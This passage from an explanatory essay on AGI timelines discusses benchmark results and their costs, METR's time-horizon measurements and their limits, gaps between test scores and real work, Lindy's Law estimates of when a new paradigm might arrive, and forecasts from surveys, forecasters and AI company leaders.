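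The choice of harness also makes it harder to tell how much credit the model deserves. With a harness built by NVIDIA, the older Claude Opus 5 cleared every level, although it had scored only 30.2% in the standard one. The weaker model therefore already had much of the necessary ability but lacked a good way to remember and organise its work.

Rodionov's experiments suggest that models still don't reliably supply this for themselves. His general agent had instructions explaining how to restart a lost game. When he moved the decision to restart into a simple script, the agent closed 34% to 60% of the gap with an agent that had procedures written for these games. In a separate test with mazes, he let agents practise on seven tutorials first. The practice lowered the scores of agents that used GPT-5.5, though it would rarely make a person do worse. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it helped at the lower effort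 setting and had mixed effects at the higher one.

Cost is another difference from people. The 99.9% run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, so the same money would have paid for about 1,470 human attempts. The energy a brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent if bought as electricity.

### How long a task can AI complete?

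METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It gives them tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take over the same ones. It then fits a curve to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, the model's 50% time horizon. For one plausible steepness of the curve, the chance of success is

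p = h / (h + t)

where h is the horizon and t is the time a person would need. A model with a horizon of 16 hours would then complete 80% of four-hour tasks, since 16 / (16 + 4) = 0.8, and 20% of 64-hour tasks. The horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works. An AI may finish a four-hour task in a few minutes.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the time horizon of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and that of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January update, notes that METR originally found the horizon doubling every seven months, which multiplies it by about 3.3 each year. For recent models, it doubled about every three and a half months, which multiplies it by more than ten each year.

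Individual values are less exact than this trend suggests. AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein, puts Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours and 50 minutes. METR's January table, which uses a revised set of tasks, lists 5 hours and 20 minutes. A correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%.

METR has also run out of sufficiently long tasks. In May 2026 it could say only that the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Later figures are mostly extrapolations. For example, Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used an internal Anthropic index to estimate that the strongest available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. METR hasn't tested models on enough tasks of that length to confirm his estimate.

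### Tests and real work

Data from inside AI companies show models succeeding on much shorter tasks than METR's method suggests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data that OpenAI and Google had published about the tasks their employees give to AI. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear requests and broken tools. Estimates based on METR's method were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

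Part of the gap arises because METR takes its human times from skilled programmers who are new to the code. Someone who knows the code well may be up to ten times faster, but that would still leave a gap of three or four times. Naam attributes the rest to the messiness of real work, since METR needs tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and few tasks in a company are so clear-cut.

More scaling could close a 33-fold gap in about five doublings, or less than two years at METR's recent rate. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026. His adjustments are open to dispute, and people may give better models harder or vaguer tasks, which would hide some of the progress. Still, the data come from real work and are the best available reason to doubt that METR's trend applies outside its tests.

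Flaws in the tests can also make scores too high or too low. In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of fixing software bugs, no longer measured coding ability well. Leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which inflates scores. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores. Published results can also change. TNW reports that OpenAI changed five figures in its announcement of Astra after publication. The score of a competing model, Claude Fable 5.1, on a difficult mathematics test went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%.

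Research is harder to mark automatically than software, and it requires judgement about which results matter. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

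Two cases are too few to give a reliable success rate, the judges had already worked on the same questions, and both models are older than Astra. But the agents failed in a way that neither loss nor a puzzle score measures. They could write and run the experiments but didn't produce research that the experts would accept. Reinforcement learning can improve this if developers find a way to reward good research judgement. That is hard because the value of a research idea may not be clear for years, whereas a program can check a proof or a sorted list in a moment.

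## What timelines follow from each view?

The view that AI needs something new doesn't imply that AGI is far away, though people who hold it often draw that conclusion. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks present systems still lack continual learning, good memory and consistent reasoning, and Marcus counts him among those who no longer believe in pure scaling. Yet in October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Predicting a date requires estimating how long it will take to find the missing piece and then build it into a large system.

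### How long until the next transformer?

Scott Alexander estimates the search time in Astral Codex Ten with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. If a paradigm, or basic approach, has lasted t years, the chance that it will last more than s further years is

t / (t + s)

The formula assumes that we are observing the paradigm at a random moment in its life, so there is a 75% chance that at most three quarters of its life is over. The transformer is nine years old. If that is at most three quarters of its life, it has at least three years left. The formula therefore gives a 25% chance that something replaces it within three years and, by the same reasoning, a 50% chance within nine. For deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, Alexander counts from 2010, which gives a 25% chance of replacement within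 about five years and a 50% chance within sixteen.

Alexander concludes that even people who think LLMs are a dead end should take the next three to five years seriously, because many believers in LLMs expect AGI to take about that long. Although the easy discoveries may come first, he argues that a growing field has more researchers, which usually keeps the time between advances roughly constant, and that AI may soon do some of the research itself. He therefore considers the rule too cautious.

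The result depends heavily on what one thinks has to be replaced:

| What has to be replaced | Starting date | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| today's reasoning models | 2024 | 8 months | 2 years |
| the transformer | 2017 | 3 years | 9 years |
| deep learning | 2010 | 5 years | 16 years |
| networks with several layers | 1967 | 20 years | 59 years |
| the design in von Neumann's 1945 report | 1945 | 27 years | 81 years |

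By this rule, people who object only to the transformer can expect a replacement fairly soon, but those who think the modern digital computer must be replaced should expect to wait decades.

We can also test the rule by counting advances instead of measuring the time since the last one. Alexander's list has two advances since 2010 that are at least as big as the transformer, deep learning and the transformer itself, or about one every eight years. If they come at random at that rate, the chance of another within three years is 1 − e^(−3/8), or 31%, which is close to Alexander's 25%. The results differ much more for long waits. Lindy's Law gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years, while the constant rate gives about 3%.

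Both methods rely on very little evidence. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott used similar reasoning on the Berlin Wall when he visited it in 1969, eight years after its construction. He gave it a 50% chance of standing for between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later. But the formula takes no account of how walls, politics or neural networks work. Knowledge of how well a specific alternative works should carry more weight.

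Alexander's conclusion also depends on one advance being enough. If AGI needs two independent discoveries, each as hard to find as the transformer, the chance of having both within three years is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%. It reaches 25% after nine years and 50% after about 22. The next big advance might also be something AGI doesn't need, such as a much cheaper way to do what LLMs already do.

### From a discovery to a working system

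A new programming language would probably add the least delay. PyTorch came out in early 2017, and by 2019 it was used in most of the papers that named their software framework at several leading AI conferences. Two or three years is therefore a reasonable estimate for how long adoption would take, and coding agents could shorten that time by translating existing programs. AI work could continue in the meantime, because Python can run the same computations. If Domingos is right about tensor logic, the right language has already been found and only has to be built. Showing that a language is useful could still take far longer, as it has for MeTTa, whose design Goertzel proposed in 2020.

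A new architecture has to work at a large scale before anyone can tell whether it is general. The transformer took five years to get from the 2017 paper to ChatGPT. Alexander argues that developers spent most of that time scaling up, and that a laboratory with today's computing power could scale up a new architecture much faster. Mamba's adoption supports his argument. Researchers published this state-space model in December 2023, and by 2026 NVIDIA was using layers of this kind in the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra. But Mamba runs well on GPUs and fits between ordinary transformer layers. A more radical design might do neither, so it could take longer to scale up.

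If scaling up takes two years, Alexander's numbers for replacing the transformer give a 25% chance of a large working system by about 2031 and a 50% chance by about 2037. Alexander says laboratories won't risk a new paradigm while LLMs keep improving, so they might also start late. If LLMs stall, he expects only a few months of confusion before one of the existing alternatives works, which is optimistic if none of them is the right one.

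Hardware takes the longest if it depends on new physics. Google began designing its first AI chip, the TPU, in 2013 and had it working in data centres by 2015, but the TPU was a digital chip made in an existing type of factory. Extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits on today's chips, took more than thirty years to go from the first experiments in the 1980s to mass production in 2019. Intel introduced its neuromorphic chip Loihi in 2017, and eight years later researchers were still testing its successor on a small language model. Analogue, thermodynamic and quantum devices are also at an early stage for AI, so a fair guess is that any of them would take ten to twenty years to reach large data centres. That would put AGI in the late 2030s or the 2040s if AGI needs them. If they would only make AGI cheaper, AGI could arrive before them, on digital chips.

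### What the forecasters are forecasting

Forecasts of AGI can differ by decades because they are about different events. In October 2023 Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the wording alone made a difference of 69 years.

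The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition. The AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Metaculus, a forecasting website, asks about a "general AI system" that also has to assemble a model car from instructions, so the date could depend on progress in robotics. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used a much looser definition when he said that AGI already exists. R&D World explains that he meant an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and that he gave 100,000 such agents no chance of building NVIDIA.

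The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. The group forecasts several milestones separately. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher would be as useful for research as a whole. The group uses "AGI" only for an AI that can match the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. An automated coder could fall far short of that if it couldn't, for example, teach a class or negotiate a contract.

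Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain a simple way to forecast the automated coder. They define uplift as the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated it at 2 in August 2026, with the part above 1 doubling every five months, and he thought an uplift of 20 would correspond to an automated coder. The part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19:

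log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 ≈ 21 months

That puts the automated coder in May 2028. But Kokotajlo regarded 1.04 as something like a lower limit for the present uplift, and starting from there would take 8.9 doublings and delay the date to spring 2030. The group also extrapolated revenue and METR's time horizons before settling on the dates in this table:

| Forecaster | Event | Condition | Forecast |
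|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | automated coder | development as fast as technically feasible | medians of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland) |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | general AI, including robotics | none | median of October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | machines better and cheaper at every task | no major disruption to science | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
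| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | better than 90th-percentile professionals | AGI exists before 2100 | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | same as above | same as above | 50% by 2047 |

The figures in the last two rows assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Multiplying that by the conditional figures gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, so the unconditional median falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, also gave 80%.

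### The dates that critics and company leaders give

Critics of LLMs often expect AGI sooner than the median expert in the large surveys. LeCun and Chollet, who both want a new architecture, are two examples. In January 2025 LeCun predicted that something better would replace the present approach in three to five years. A few months earlier, he had said that getting his own alternative to work would take years, "if not a decade". Chollet told Dwarkesh Patel in August 2025 that he had shortened his estimate for AGI from about ten years to about five, or around 2030.

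Marcus has mostly predicted when AGI won't arrive. At the end of 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that by the end of 2027 no AI would be able to do eight of ten difficult tasks, such as writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. Winning that bet would be little evidence about whether AGI will arrive by 2035.

Leaders of AI companies give earlier dates, though they have companies to promote. According to R&D World, Greg Brockman put progress towards AGI at 70 to 80% in spring 2026 and expected it to arrive within a couple of years. Altman's remark to second-year students at Stanford implies AGI by about 2028. Hassabis said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, and in May 2026 that it might come around 2030. Tom's Guide adds that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AGI more seriously, so his statements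 aren't purely forecasts.

Their record is still better than one might expect. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than happened, and AI experts had also expected slower progress. Company leaders had expected slightly faster progress than happened, and what they expected in six months typically took six to eighteen.

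In a similar example, experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026 predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours. This is a good reason to move the experts' dates for AGI earlier, but we can't calculate from it how much earlier they should be. Forecasters can underestimate progress on tests and still be right that the last few abilities will take a long time.

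### What changed in November 2026

Press reports about Kokotajlo's forecasts conflict. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reported in October that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 in January, while the Turkish newspaper article *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı* says he gives about a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2029. In his own statements, collected in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, his AGI median was 2028 as of April 2025, the end of 2029 as of August and 2030 as of November. His timelines then shortened, with the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moving his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

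The biggest change came in November 2026, after METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, the probability of this had been below 4%.

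All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose, although the group argues that companies should. Its methods put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. But the methods aren't independent evidence, because several start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data. The group published quickly and says its modelling may contain mistakes.

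Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate either, because Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He accepts the general conclusion, but in *Quickly, There’s No Time* he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Naam's data from real work at OpenAI and Google suggest slower progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

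### Do the forecasts allow for a missing idea?

None of the numerical forecasts in the table includes a separate step for discovering a new paradigm. The AI Futures Project's model treats better methods as steady growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency. A new architecture would be part of the average rate of progress, and the model has no setting in which progress stops until someone finds one. The forecasters then adjust the model's results by judgement. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland lengthened his forecast to allow for unknown limitations of the model and for shortages of training data. Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%. People who answer surveys can also allow for a missing idea, but readers can't tell from a single date how much they did.

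AI that speeds up research could shorten the search for a new idea. If it made new paradigms arrive 1.7 times as fast, Alexander's median of nine years would fall to about five. But METR measured progress within existing methods, and finding a new paradigm may be harder to speed up. Altman expects models to help find the next architecture. If models generalise badly, as Sutskever believes, they might be worst at the unfamiliar thinking this search requires. The disagreement is partly about whether AI can discover what general AI requires without already being general.

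Someone who is unsure whether anything is missing can combine the possibilities. Suppose she gives present methods a 30% chance of being enough, and if they are, a 60% chance of producing AGI by the end of 2031. Suppose she also thinks that otherwise one advance as big as the transformer is missing, and that developers would need two years to scale it up. Somebody would have to find it by the end of 2029, which has a 25% chance by Alexander's rule. Her total is

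0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.355

or about 36%. If she thinks the missing advance is as big as deep learning itself, the chance of finding it in three years is 3/19, and her total falls to 29%. If she thinks AGI would otherwise need a computer based on new physics, which would take at least ten years to build in large numbers, almost nothing remains except the 18% from the possibility that present methods are enough.
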